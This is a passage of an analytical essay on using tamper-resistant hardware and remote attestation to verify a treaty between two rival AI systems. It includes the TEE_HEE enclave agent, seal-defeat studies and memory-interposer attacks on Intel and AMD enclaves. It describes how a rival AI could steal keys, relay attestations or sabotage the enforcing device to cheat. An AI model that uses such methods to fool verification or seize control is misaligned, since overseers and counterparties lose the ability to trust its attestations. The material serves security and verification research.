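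*Trustworthy Computing* argues that a safe Sheriff is still easier to build than an AI that could safely run the world. The Sheriff's task is short, so a slight misunderstanding of what the group wants has little time to grow into a large one. The Sheriff also only needs to be capable enough to defeat one opponent. But that opponent may force it to become very capable, and a short task gives no protection if the Sheriff is dangerous from the moment it wins.

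The Sheriff would be much weaker with only two rivals. If 19 of 20 equal members each lend it 90 per cent of their computing power, it has about 17 times as much as the remaining member. According to the post, even that might not be enough against an AI that had learned to use its computers a thousand times more efficiently, unless the Gateway controlled some resource that the AI couldn't do without. With two equal members, the loyal one could give the Sheriff only 0.9 times what the other has, so the Sheriff would start out behind. A and B therefore can't count on punishing a breach afterwards, and need something like the Gateway to control the resources before either side can break the agreement.

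The Gateway is also the part that the successor could most easily imitate, since its work is much like the treaty program's. Joint construction would fill a gap in *Trustworthy Computing*, which doesn't explain how the members could verify the machine that runs the Gateway.

### An account that only a program could open

In October 2024, developers from Nous Research and Teleport, a project linked to the cryptocurrency research group Flashbots, handed over an account on X, formerly Twitter, to an AI agent called TEE_HEE in a way that outsiders could check. Phala's *Truth of AI Agent* dates the agent's launch to 29 October. The agent ran in a secure enclave, a region of a processor meant to prevent even the machine's owner from reading or altering its contents.

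Nous Research's *Setting your pet rock free* describes the handover.

1. The developers gave the program in the enclave the password to an email account. The program checked that the account had no recovery options, generated a new password inside the enclave, and changed the old one.
2. The program logged in to the X account and changed that password too. It linked the X account to the email account it now controlled, removed any phone number and connected apps, and ended all other sessions.
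3. It obtained an access token, with which it could post without going through the website.
4. Immediately after the password change, the processor produced an attestation that included the name of the X account.

The attestation also contained a hash of the whole virtual machine (the software environment in which the agent ran) and its starting parameters, details of the hardware configuration, and a chain of signatures leading back to Intel, which made the processor. The developers published the source code so anyone could compile it and compare the hash. A reader who trusted Intel could then conclude that the developers no longer knew the password.

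The agent's independence was limited. The language model that wrote its posts ran elsewhere, and the developers relied on an outside service, OpenRouter, to pass on the model's answers faithfully. The attestation covered the program around the model but not the model itself. The program was also set to reveal the passwords to the developers after seven days so that they could recover the account. The agent ran on one machine, and the developers wrote that "we can simply pull the power plug". X could presumably also have taken the account back, since the company controls the computers that store it.

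Even so, the experiment shows that a program can take over an existing asset and prove that it has shut out the previous owner. The program changed the password before signing the statement, so the statement was evidence that the transfer had already happened.

Commercial hardware can now attest more than this agent did. Server processors from Intel and AMD can sign a measurement of a whole virtual machine taken at startup, along with a short piece of data chosen by the software inside. Nvidia's data-centre accelerators, from the H100 onward, can sign reports about their own firmware and settings. These measurements don't automatically identify the neural network in use, so the measured software has to hash the weights and include the result in the data it submits for signing. A and B could use such a system to run the network that advises the treaty program. They would need their own device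 for the treaty program itself, because these signatures all depend on keys certified by the manufacturer, and researchers with physical access to some of these processors have extracted their attestation keys.

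## Detecting and responding to tampering

The successor signs its attestations with a key stored in a physical box. If B has access to the box for an hour while A's guards are elsewhere, B may be able to copy the key or change the circuits that use it. Engineers protect such boxes in three ways, which differ in who has to notice an attack and how soon.

Thick steel or hard resin only delays an attacker, so guards have to notice the attack and arrive before the attacker gets through. A tamper-evident box may be easy to open, but opening it leaves a trace, which an inspector has to find before anyone next relies on the contents. A tamper-responding box detects an attack without human help and destroys its secrets before the attacker reaches them. It may have only milliseconds to do so.

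Before the handover, evidence of tampering is enough, because if A finds a broken seal, it keeps its resources and the rivals start again with another device. After the handover, A has given up its means of fighting, so it can no longer act on a broken seal. Petrie and Aarne (2025) make a similar distinction in *Part II*, the second of three reports on hardware that would let AI developers prove how they use their chips. Evidence of tampering deters an adversary who wants to stay hidden, and it is enough for claims about what a chip did. A promise about the future needs a device that disables itself when tampered with, because evidence doesn't deter an adversary willing to cheat openly.

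### How an inspector checks a seal

A passive seal uses no electricity. To fit a typical one, A threads a wire through the lid and body of the box and closes the ends in a small capsule. It then records the serial number and photographs a feature that is hard to reproduce, such as random scratches inside the capsule. Weeks later, an inspector checks the number, tugs at the wire, looks for cuts and glue, and compares the scratches with the photograph. If this requires cutting the seal off and taking it to a laboratory, the inspector fits a new one.

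Roger Johnston led a team that tried to defeat such seals at two US national laboratories, first Los Alamos and later Argonne. Defeating a seal means reaching what it protects without leaving evidence that the seal's usual inspection would find. Johnston and Garcia's *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices* reports on 94 designs, most of them widely used in industry and the US government. The team defeated all 94, in 132 different ways.

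| | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for one practised person | 4.3 minutes | 3 seconds | 125 minutes |
| Cost of tools, materials and services | $56 | $0.15 | $750 |

One person could easily carry the tools for any of these attacks. Expensive seals were hardly better than cheap ones. On average, each extra dollar in price added less than a second to the time an attack took. Argonne National Laboratory's *Defeating Existing Tamper-Indicating Seals* later reported that the team had studied 244 seals in detail.

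In all 132 cases, then, an inspector who followed the normal procedure would have passed a box that someone had opened. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Tamper Indicating Seals* (2006) describes defeating seals as "mostly about fooling people, not beating hardware". Johnston and Garcia believed that, for many of the seals, guards would detect far more tampering if they knew the most likely attacks and watched for them. They also thought that small, cheap changes would make most of the seals much harder to beat.

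The defeat times don't include the work of inventing and practising each attack, and only three of the 94 designs were electronic. Even so, Johnston (2006), in *Some Comments on Choosing Seals & on PSA Label Seals*, says that every seal can be defeated and that makers and users typically overestimate how hard their seals are to defeat. If inspectors visit the successor once a month, B has about 10,000 times as long to defeat a seal as the average defeat took.

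A and B can do better than most users of seals. Johnston's team was able to practise on seals of the same design, sometimes with information from the manufacturer. If A makes its own seal and shows it to nobody until it is on the box, B has nothing to practise on. B can add its own seal, and each side then inspects the one it made. Petrie and Aarne suggest combining seals with round-the-clock video, as nuclear inspectors do. They find it reassuring that an attacker would struggle to tamper unnoticed with a large fraction of the chips in a data centre, but that doesn't help A and B if the successor is a single device.

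A conventional seal has to preserve evidence of an entry until the next inspection, which gives the intruder time to remove it. *New Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, Warner and colleagues, 2006) proposes "anti-evidence" seals, which store secret information indicating that nobody has opened them and erase it when somebody does. The intruder then has to restore a secret it never knew, which is harder than hiding a scratch. The successor's signing key could serve as this secret. If opening the box that holds the key erases it, a fresh attestation signed with the key is evidence that the box is still closed.

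### Devices that erase their own keys

IBM has sold devices that work this way since the late 1990s, when it introduced the 4758, a plug-in card that stores cryptographic keys and computes with them. *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (Immler, Obermaier and colleagues) examines a later card in the line, the 4765.

A plastic envelope printed with conductive tracks wraps the card's whole circuit board. The tracks zigzag over four layers with no visible gap, and on the most sensitive layer they are at most 0.3 millimetres apart. An opaque resin, hard to drill or dissolve, makes the envelope difficult to remove. A circuit inside continuously measures the tracks' electrical resistance and erases the keys if it changes. Drilling through the envelope will almost certainly trigger this by cutting or damaging a track. The layout of the tracks varies from card to card,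 so an attacker can't dismantle one card to learn where to drill the next. Other sensors can detect signs of tampering such as light inside the envelope.

The card keeps its keys in memory that loses its contents without power. A battery powers this memory and the monitoring circuit while the card is switched off, so the card is monitored for tampering from the factory onwards. If the battery runs out, the keys are lost. An attacker therefore can't preserve the keys by cutting the power, unless the memory is very cold, because cold memory can hold its contents for some time. This is one reason such devices also monitor temperature.

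The US standard FIPS 140-3 grades the security of cryptographic devices on four levels. Level 2 requires that tampering leave evidence, and Level 3 also requires the device to respond when someone opens a cover or door. Level 4 requires an envelope around the entire device that detects and responds to penetration from any direction, with or without outside power. It also requires protection against abnormal temperatures and voltages.

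Designs that reach the same level can differ greatly. HP's Atalla card also reached Level 4, under the previous version of the standard, FIPS 140-2. It has two covers clamped tightly together, and prying them apart opens electrical contacts. The tracks in its covers are 1 millimetre wide and 1 millimetre apart, much coarser than IBM's. The only apparent difference Immler and colleagues found between the Level 3 and Level 4 versions was that the Level 4 version also erased its keys outside a certain temperature range. A therefore couldn't tell from a Level 4 certificate how small a hole could go unnoticed.

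Erasure also requires a change in how the successor's key is derived. In the start-up procedure described earlier, the device burns its secret U into fuses, which keep their state without power. B could disable the device and then read U by looking for the burnt fuses under a microscope. A and B should therefore create a second secret, V, in the same way as U, but store it only in the battery-backed memory. The device would derive its keys from H(U ‖ V), so erasing V would make U useless.

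### Covers that form their own key

Immler's team published a design in 2018 that does without the battery. Its cover, 14 centimetres square, contains 16 electrodes in one layer and 16 in another, running across each other. Each crossing stores a little electric charge. The exact amount depends on tiny irregularities that arise when the factory etches the tracks, and these differ from one cover to the next. The device compares neighbouring crossings, which gives it 128 values, and rounds each to one of a few dozen levels. Together, the rounded values determine a key. (Engineers call a component whose irregularities identify it in this way a physically unclonable function, or PUF.)

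1. After assembly, the device measures the cover and derives the key. It encrypts its secrets with the key, stores some data that will help it correct small measurement errors, and discards the key.
2. At each start, the device tests the tracks for breaks and short circuits. It then measures the cover again, which takes about 0.4 seconds, recovers the same key and decrypts the secrets.
3. While running, it continues to measure the cover. If something changes, it erases the decrypted secrets from working memory.

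The device gets its key by measuring irregularities in its cover, and the key isn't stored anywhere when the device is off. Drilling through the cover changes the irregularities, so the next measurement gives the wrong key.

The team measured 115 covers. At room temperature, each value was wrong in at most 0.1 per cent of measurements on average. With 128 values, up to 12 per cent of starts would contain at least one error, so the device needs error correction. The team also tested three covers between −20 and +60 °C, and temperature typically caused errors in fewer than three to five values.

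It then attacked the covers with drills.

| Damage | Values changed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| 0.3 mm hole | at least 23 |
| 5 mm hole, tracks reconnected with fine wire | 18 |
| 0.3 mm hole, tracks reconnected | 8 |

Before testing the unrepaired holes, the team had to switch off the search for broken tracks, which would have raised the alarm at once. The team also made the attack through the 5-millimetre hole easier than a real one, for instance by repairing one of the two layers from the inside before mounting the cover. The tracks are laid out so that even a 0.2-millimetre hole always cuts one, but a 0.1-millimetre hole may miss them all.

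The repaired 0.3-millimetre hole is at the limit of what the design can protect against. B would have to guess only eight values, and Immler's estimate of how unpredictable each one is implies about 200 million combinations, which an ordinary computer could try. But B would still have to read the other 120 values through the same hole, and the team knew of no way to do that. A second measurement, which records the charge at each crossing individually instead of comparing neighbours, also revealed the repair clearly. However, the designers were testing their own cover, and they lacked the tools to try patching the hole with a piece of another cover, an attack they considered promising.

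### Enclosures for AI chips and servers

A simple processor running the treaty program would fit under a cover like this. A successor that pursues a merged goal would need AI accelerators, the specialised chips that run large neural networks. These are harder to seal because each can give off up to 1,200 watts of heat. Petrie and Aarne describe several ways to remove the heat. Air could pass through a metal foam that leaves no straight path for a tool. Liquid could circulate in a closed loop inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second loop at the wall. An enclosure could also surround a whole rack of chips. Opening it for repairs would defeat its purpose, so the builders would have to include spare chips from the start.

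Sealed servers already exist. NIST's *Certificate #3932*, issued under FIPS 140-2, covers Private Machines' ENFORCER R1, a module with a Level 4 enclosure that erases its secrets as soon as someone tampers with it. Such a certificate requires tests by an accredited outside laboratory. HashiCorp, a business partner of the company, describes a related product in *Private Machines* as the first Level 4 server ready for cloud use. A newer model was awaiting review under FIPS 140-3 in September 2025, according to sec-certs' *ENFORCER R2* (2025).

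In their April 2025 report, Petrie and Aarne counted four products on sale with the highest rating, all from IBM or Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, but the makers reveal little about how the protections work. A and B can't accept this secrecy, even if customers may, because each needs to know that the enclosure has no weakness that only the other knows about. Petrie and Aarne also think that a state could probably get through the best enclosures available.

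Products specifically for AI chips are at an earlier stage. In a job advertisement that jonathan h posted on LessWrong, the start-up TamperSec says it is developing enclosures that prevent changes to AI chips even at the scale of nanometres. BSides Las Vegas' *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), the summary of a conference talk, reports attempts to destroy a graphics processor with small explosive charges. Some arrangements pulverised the chip and others left it intact, and the speaker had not yet connected the charges to a tamper sensor. Petrie and Aarne list less violent methods, such as a burst of excess voltage from a capacitor.

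They propose their own tamper-evident enclosure, which could be fitted to existing data centres within one to three years. They estimate that adapting known methods would take 2 to 10 person-years and want an outside team to attack the result. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates chips that destroy themselves when opened as moderately feasible and one to five years away. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) still lists protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, as an open challenge.

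### False alarms and missed attacks

A sensor can't perfectly distinguish attacks from harmless disturbances. Suppose a sensor takes one reading a second. In normal conditions, the readings follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1. An attack raises the reading by 7 for only one second, because the attacker then disables the sensor. The device erases its keys whenever a reading exceeds a threshold.

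| Threshold | False alarms | Chance of missing the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 a year | 2% |
| 6 | one in 32 years | 16% |
| 7 | one in 25,000 years | 50% |

The designers can improve on this by requiring two high readings in a row. With a threshold of 4, false alarms would again occur about once in 32 years, but the device would miss only 0.3 per cent of attacks that lasted for two readings. However, the attacker would get an extra second. Petrie and Aarne suggest a network of sensors that can each trigger the response independently, so that the attacker can't succeed by disabling one. This increases false alarms, and ten such sensors with a threshold of 6 would produce one about every three years.

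The calculation assumes that each reading varies independently, but real disturbances can last for hours and affect every sensor. IBM's 4765 card is built to operate only between 10 and 35 °C, and a delivery van can get much hotter or colder. Immler and colleagues report that suppliers typically send such cards by priority shipping, in insulated boxes with gel packs, so that the cards don't erase their keys in transit.

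A cover that forms its own key has the same trade-off in its error correction. If the device can correct five wrong values, it will still start on a hot day, but it will also correct five of the eight values that a careful attacker has damaged. The attacker then has to guess only the remaining three, which have about 1,300 possible combinations. An attacker can get all five corrections by working at the temperature at which the device first derived the key.

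How many false alarms A should tolerate depends on what happens after one. In the units used earlier, a successful attack reduces A's payoff from 50 to 0, while a false alarm that sends the rivals back to open conflict reduces it to 35. A should then accept up to three false alarms to prevent one successful attack. But if both rivals have shut down, an erasure may leave nobody in charge of the resources, and a false alarm could reduce A's payoff as much as an attack would.

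Covers that form their own key make many false alarms reversible. If the device shuts down in a heatwave, it loses only the copy of its secrets in working memory. It can derive the key again once the cover has cooled, whereas a battery-backed card that erases its keys in the heat cannot recover them.

### Setting off the alarm on purpose

B must get through the enclosure without raising the alarm to take over the successor, but it can destroy the successor just by raising the alarm. It could do this with a drill, or with a heater if the device erases its keys above a certain temperature. Each sensor that makes a takeover harder therefore also gives B another way to destroy the device.

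If B destroys the successor and both sides return to a conflict worth 35 each, B loses 15. But if A has handed over everything while B has kept a hidden force, B could destroy the successor and take the 90 units that go to a side that fights an undefended rival. B could also threaten to do so unless A agreed to better terms.

If a treaty penalised whichever side set off the tampering alarm, one side could set it off and frame the other. It is safer to restart the successor on exactly the same terms, whoever was to blame. Neither side then gains from the restart itself, although someone still has to prevent theft while the successor is down.

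Using three devices in different places avoids a dilemma that arises with a single spare. If messages from the spare stopped, the first device couldn't distinguish between B destroying the spare and B cutting the connection. If the first device kept running, B could create two successors giving conflicting orders by cutting the connection. If it stopped, B could shut everything down by destroying the spare.

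1. Device 1 acts as the successor and sends the other two a signed copy of every decision.
2. Each day it also sends them a signed "all OK" message, like the one Petrie and Aarne propose for AI chips, and they acknowledge it.
3. Device 1 shuts down for good once five days have passed since it sent the last message that either of the others acknowledged.
4. If neither device 2 nor device 3 has received a message for seven days, device 2 takes over, with device 3 acknowledging its messages.

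If B destroys any one device, the other two can continue. If B isolates device 1, that device stops at least two days before device 2 takes over, as long as their clocks are roughly right. The factories and data centres should stay locked during that gap so that B can't seize them.

Spares also help with accidental false alarms. If each device has one every 32 years on average, independently of the others, the chance that two of the three have one in the same year is about 0.3 per cent. However, the rivals now have to draw three devices from the original batch instead of one. If B altered one device in a batch of 20, the chance of drawing it rises from 5 to 15 per cent, and the rivals would have to build 60 devices to bring it back to 5 per cent. Each extra device that can act alone also gives B another one to try to take over.

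A and B have to replace a destroyed device quickly, since the loss of a second one would stop the successor. If both have shut down, as in Dai's version, the successor has to build its own replacement with neither rival watching. A and B could instead leave it sealed blank devices from the original batch, but B could keep destroying devices until none were left. For that case, the treaty could require the locks on all resources to stay closed until both sides sign a new agreement. B's hidden force would then have to break into each site, and the length of the delay would depend on the strength of the locks.

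## Adversaries who can open, copy or rebuild the hardware

Enclosures and seals slow an attacker down, but some attackers will get through, and others don't need to open the enclosure. How much B can do to the successor depends on B's tools, so the table sorts adversaries by the tools they have. Each adversary can also do everything that those in the rows above can do.

| Adversary | What it can do | What fails first |
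|---|---|---|
| Software attacker | Run programs on the machine and replace its stored software | The assumption that the program is still behaving as it did when the loader measured it |
| Probe attacker | Connect cheap equipment to exposed wiring | The secrecy of everything that leaves the processor chip |
| Laboratory | Open the chip, read its memory, cut and add connections | The secrecy of keys inside the chip, and the permanence of write-once memory |
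| Factory | Manufacture replacement chips | The assumption that the device is still the one the rivals built |

A software attacker exploits a bug in the treaty program after it has started. This leaves the measurement M unchanged, so attestation does not reveal the attack. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to the technology that protects customers' data on AMD's server processors, notes the same limit. The rivals' main protection against such an attack is the formal proof of the treaty program.

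A probe attacker can read the signals on any wire outside the chip and measure the chip's power use and timing. According to *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026), attackers can also disable a security feature by disturbing particular signals with laser or electromagnetic pulses. A laboratory can read out a chip's logic and memory with the ion beams and optical probes that engineers use to find faults. A factory can put a hidden function into the root of trust before anyone uses it, or build a substitute later.

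### What a stolen key can do

In the attestation exchange described earlier, B already knows the measurement and version that A expects and can read A's random number when it arrives, so B lacks only the device key.

If B extracts that key, an ordinary computer can take the successor's place. It puts A's number and the right measurement in a statement, signs it with the key, and runs whatever program B likes. It could simulate the treaty program faithfully for years, then depart from it when B chooses. All of A's checks would still pass, because attestation proves only that whatever answered has the key.

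More attestations don't help A rule out a stolen key. Suppose A initially sees a 60 per cent chance that the successor runs the right software, a 20 per cent chance that it runs the wrong software and its key is safe, and a 20 per cent chance that B has the key. A valid attestation rules out the second possibility. The other two now have chances of 75 and 25 per cent, so A is more confident in the software but also more worried about theft. Further attestations would not change either figure. A wants 93 per cent confidence in each of its claims, so it needs physical evidence about the key, from guards, seals or sensors.

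B does have to get at the successor itself, though, because A certified only that device's key.

### Relaying questions to another device

B may not need to steal a key if it can pass off an uncompromised device's answers as those of a compromised one. *simTPM* (2019) credits Bryan Parno with first identifying this problem, known as the cuckoo attack. A compromised computer sends the inspector's questions to an uncompromised device elsewhere, then returns that device's answers, with their genuine signatures, as its own. *PRA-TLS* (2026) describes a current version, in which a compromised program forwards the request to another machine that has the expected software. An inspector who checks only the signature and the measurement will accept the compromised program.

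The two preferred remedies, according to *simTPM*, are to connect the inspector to the security chip by a dedicated wire, or to know in advance the public key of the chip in the intended machine. A and B have already done the second, so B can't have another device answer for the successor. But B could still relay questions to the successor itself.

B could leave the real successor running but connect a machine of its own to the warehouse locks. The successor's attestation to A that it is running the treaty program would be true, but B's machine would control the locks. To prevent this, each lock must also check that its orders are signed with the successor's current temporary key. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) separates attacks that pass through a live, genuine machine from those that copy its secret state elsewhere. Switching off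 the successor stops the first kind, but a copied key keeps working even after the successor is destroyed.

B could also gain time with a relay, by putting a replica of the successor's box in the guarded room and taking the real device to a laboratory. When A visits and asks a question, the replica forwards it to the real device and returns the correct answer. *On the Root of Trust Identification Problem* (2020) considers a device that answers only questions that arrive through a particular socket. That stops malicious software on a nearby computer, but B could plug its relay into the right socket.

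Measuring the delay is more promising. *Misbinding Attacks on Secure Device Pairing and Bootstrapping* (2019) reports a proposal by Fink and colleagues to time the round trip between question and answer. A signal can travel at most 300 metres in a microsecond, so if A can predict the device's response time to within a microsecond, the real device can be no more than 150 metres away. But if the signing time varies by a tenth of a millisecond, the device could be 15 kilometres away. The rivals would therefore need a circuit that returns a few random bits almost instantly and signs a record of them afterwards.

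Timing can sometimes expose a simulation as well. A might send a calculation that takes the successor's chip 10 seconds but would take the fastest simulator A knows of 20 seconds. But if B can manufacture its own chips, it may have a faster simulator that A doesn't know about.

### Three attacks on secure enclaves in 2025

Probe attacks on commercial processors became much cheaper in 2025. Server processors from Intel and AMD can encrypt a protected program's memory so the machine's owner can't read it. Three sets of results showed that someone with access to the motherboard can bypass this protection with an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the memory and its slot.

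| Attack | Systems affected | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon processors, and AMD SEV | On Intel, the ability to read and change protected memory, which exposes attestation keys |
| WireTap | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon processors | Secrets in protected memory, including attestation keys |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX on newer Xeon processors, and AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5 processors | The key from which Intel attestations derive their authority, and signing keys from a program under AMD's protection |

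Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM. KU Leuven says that the attack's interposer cost less than 50 euros and that an attacker could use it without leaving any trace. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue developed WireTap, then extended it to a newer type of memory as TEE.fail. They built their equipment with soldering irons, tweezers and second-hand parts. *TEE.fail* puts the cost at under $1,000, while earlier work had cited around $170,000 for such a setup.

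All three attacks exploit the fact that writing the same value to the same address twice produces the same encrypted result. In WireTap and TEE.fail, an eavesdropper who has learnt which encrypted result stands for which value can recognise the value without the encryption key. Battering RAM makes two addresses refer to the same physical memory, so data protected at one address becomes accessible through the other.

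TEE.fail has the most serious consequences for attestation. The team extracted Intel's certification key from a machine that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date, which let them sign attestations for programs running without any protection. In a relay attack, they also passed off an attestation from an Nvidia accelerator in another computer as their own. They then attacked Secret, a blockchain network that processes confidential contracts. All the machines that validate Secret's transactions share one master key, so attacking one machine exposed the whole network's confidential data.

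These results weaken the evidence from TEE_HEE, the AI agent whose developers used an Intel attestation to show that they no longer knew its passwords. Such an attestation is convincing only if the people making the claim can't tamper with the machine.

### Physical attacks and the makers' threat model

The makers respond that their products were never meant to withstand such attacks. Intel said, as it had in 2021, that its memory encryption does not cover attacks with an interposer, and that it would not register WireTap and Battering RAM as vulnerabilities. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) did not change that position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announced no plans for a fix, for the same reason.

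*AMD SEV-SNP* explains that the design protects customers from the cloud company as the operator of the software but relies on the company, as the host of the hardware, not to attach probes or open chips. A typical customer, such as a bank, may reasonably accept this. But if the successor runs on hardware in B's territory, B is the host, and A would have to trust its rival not to tamper with the motherboard.

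The flaw is hard to repair in existing chips. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, a software update can't change the encryption circuit. Intel adopted the present method to protect up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes. Sakurai (2026) explains in *TEE Anchor* that an earlier version for consumer processors resisted these attacks because the encryption varied with every write, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow. Some newer Xeon processors have an integrity check that adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM.

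If a treaty program needs no more than the 64 kilobytes that a 6502 can address, the rivals can put all its memory inside the processor, so no secret travels along an exposed wire. This is harder for a neural network with billions of weights. Its weights may not be secret, since both rivals can have a copy, but an attacker who can write to memory can change them. This is another reason to let the network advise and leave the decisions to the treaty program.

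Sakurai proposes a way to prove who houses an existing machine. Each processor has a unique number, and the organisation that guards the machine signs a certificate for that number. A customer checks that the number in the certificate matches the one in the attestation. An attacker can't pass this check with a key stolen from its own machine, because the maker's certificate ties that key to that machine's number. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds in tests. It doesn't protect against the organisation itself, whose physical security Sakurai assumes.

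That assumption doesn't suit rivals. They would do better to follow the Proof of Cloud Alliance, which Sakurai describes as a group of organisations that keep a joint register of processors and their locations. Members may inspect a machine in person before they register it, and each addition requires a majority vote. If A and B were the only members, a majority would require both their votes. They would still have to guard the registered machine together.

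### A root secret that software could extract

An attacker using only software can sometimes extract secrets that should require a laboratory to extract. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the secret at the root of AMD's attestation from EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP, without touching the hardware.

AMD had designed these processors so that a flaw in old software would not endanger newer versions. Each processor has a secret seed in its fuses. At start-up, permanent code hashes the seed repeatedly and gives the next layer of software only the result. Version 5 of that software receives a value hashed 250 times, and version 4 receives one hashed 251 times. An attacker who takes over version 4 would have to reverse a hash to calculate version 5's key. This protection depends on the seed staying secret, since anyone who knows it can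 calculate every version's key.

Shen and Qin ran their own code on the processor's security controller by exploiting a flaw in its permanent code. AMD had mentioned the flaw in a 2021 bulletin but gave no technical details. The researchers then discovered that the chip prevented software from reading the fuses that store the seed, but not from burning them. Burning a blank fuse changes the seed and every key derived from it, while burning an already burnt fuse changes nothing. Someone who can burn the fuses and see whether the keys change can therefore work out the original seed.

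The researchers reported the second flaw to AMD in April 2026. AMD replied that it saw no need to act, because the attack depends on the flaw it had already disclosed. Nobody can correct the permanent code in chips already sold.

Joint inspection might not have caught this mistake, because a chip can match its layout perfectly even when the layout omits a protection. The rivals' design includes two such protections, the lock fuse and the complement stored with each bit of U. Suppose the lock failed and B burned one fuse of a pair. If that fuse was already burnt, the device would start as usual. If not, the pair would read 11 and the device would halt permanently. Each attempt has an even chance of ending the attack, so B would learn about two of the 256 bits on average before it lost the device. Shen and Qin recommend similar measures for AMD's chips, either write protection or error-checking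 codes that the device actually enforces.

### Copying a chip's fingerprint

Instead of storing a secret in fuses, designers sometimes use the chip's own memory as a fingerprint. When ordinary working memory powers on, each cell settles at 0 or 1. Tiny differences between the transistors in each cell make most cells settle the same way every time, and the pattern differs from chip to chip. The memory therefore serves as a physically unclonable function, as do the electrical irregularities of Immler's cover.

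Clemens Helfmeier and colleagues showed in *Cloning Physically Unclonable Functions* (2013) that a physically unclonable function, a kind of hardware fingerprint, can be cloned. They determined the start-up pattern of one chip, then altered a second chip with a focused ion beam, which can cut and add connections. The altered chip gave the same response as the original. To their knowledge, nobody had made a physical copy of such a fingerprint before.

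The result applies to memory fingerprints but may not apply to covers. A laboratory can open a chip's case without changing how its memory cells settle, but drilling through a cover damages the fingerprint itself. B would therefore have to measure the cover without penetrating it, or read the key from inside the device while the device is using it. If B got the key, it would not need to copy the cover, because A's remote checks test only the key.

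If B has a chip factory, it can make a chip that always starts with the copied pattern. It can also reproduce the successor's whole processor, add a hidden function and load the stolen secrets. A could not tell the two devices apart by sending them questions. A would have to open the chip, which destroys it, or have watched it continuously since the draw.

Because A and B are AI systems, the risk depends partly on how much of this work an AI can do. In a 2023 study by Jason Blocklove and colleagues, GPT-4 wrote the circuit description for a small 8-bit processor in conversation with an engineer, and the team submitted the design for manufacture. AI systems have become far more capable since, so A should assume that B can design a replacement chip, and that it can analyse images of the original without human help. B would still need microscopes, ion beams and a factory, and A can look for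 those.

### Whether software can hide its own secrets

If the rivals could scramble a program so that no one could extract secrets from its code, they would not need secret hardware. They could give the successor a scrambled program containing the device key, and B could study every bit without finding the key. This kind of scrambling is called obfuscation. In its strongest form, having the scrambled code is no more useful than being able to run the program and see its answers.

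Boaz Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that no method can do this for all programs. Their proof uses two small programs that contain the same long secret numbers, α and β.

- Program C returns β if its input is α, and 0 otherwise.
- Program D takes another program as input, runs it on α, and returns 1 if the result is β. Otherwise it returns 0.

Someone who can only run C and D has practically no chance of guessing α and can't write a program that turns α into β, so both C and D always return 0. As far as they can tell, C might return 0 for every input. But if they have C's code, however well scrambled, they can give it to D, and D returns 1. They have then learned something about C that they couldn't have learned by running the programs. Barak and colleagues combined C and D into a single program that no method can obfuscate.

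For programs in the form of circuits, the proof assumes that one-way functions exist, but the result holds without that assumption because an efficient obfuscator could itself be used to build a one-way function. The theorem doesn't rule out hiding particular programs. Since then, cryptographers have constructed a weaker kind of obfuscation, which conceals only which of two equivalent programs was obfuscated. In 2020, Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai based a construction on well-studied assumptions. This weaker obfuscation can hide keys in some carefully designed programs, but known constructions take an enormous amount of computation.

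Even perfect obfuscation would not be enough for attestation. B could copy the obfuscated program, run it on a simulated machine and feed it false information about the software loaded there. The program would sign the false measurement with a genuine key, and B would not need to learn the key.

### Programs that run only once

Copying also lets B run a program again. In the toss between paperclips and staples, for instance, the loser could restore a copy saved before the toss and try again. In 2008, Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum studied one-time programs, which run on a single input of the user's choice and then never again. Such a program cannot consist of software alone, because the user could copy the software before running it.

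Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum showed that very simple hardware is enough. Each piece, called a one-time memory, holds two secret strings. The user can read either one, and the other then becomes permanently unreadable. The program is encrypted and has two keys for each input bit, one for 0 and one for 1.

1. For each input bit, the user takes the key for the value they want from a one-time memory.
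2. The other key disappears.
3. The chosen keys unlock exactly one run of the program and reveal its output.

A program with a 128-bit input needs 128 of these memories. To run it on a different input, the user would need at least one of the lost keys. The construction assumes that one-way functions exist and that nobody can read the second string after taking the first. A and B could use it to make a program that signs only one division of their resources. They would have to inspect simple memories instead of a processor that keeps secrets while it calculates, but a laboratory that could read both strings in a memory would defeat the construction.

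Quantum states alone can't provide one-time programs in general, even though nobody can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state. *Quantum One-Time Programs* (Anne Broadbent, Gus Gutoski and Douglas Stebila, 2013) explains why this is true even for ordinary programs, and even if some calculations are assumed to be infeasible. Reading a quantum state normally disturbs it, but if the program is certain to give a particular answer, the user can read that answer without disturbing the state. The user can then reverse the calculation, recover the original state and try another input. Later researchers have found quantum one-time versions of some programs with highly random outputs, where this attack doesn't apply. The 2013 paper also shows that one-time memories make it possible to turn even a quantum program into a one-time program.

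### Making an attack cost more than it gains

Security engineers accept that any lock can be opened, so they try to make opening it cost more than a thief could gain. This is enough for most purposes, since few people will spend $10,000 on an attack to get a key that protects $1,000.

The argument doesn't carry over well to a successor that controls everything the rivals own. Suppose the 100 units in dispute are worth $1 trillion, so one unit is worth $10 billion. If B takes over the successor, it gets 90 units instead of 50, a gain of $400 billion. A $100 million laboratory would cost only 0.01 units.

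The risk of getting caught is a much better deterrent. Let p be B's chance of success, and suppose that a failed attack leads to open conflict, in which B gets 35 units and so loses 15. B gains on average if

40p − 15(1 − p) > 0.01,

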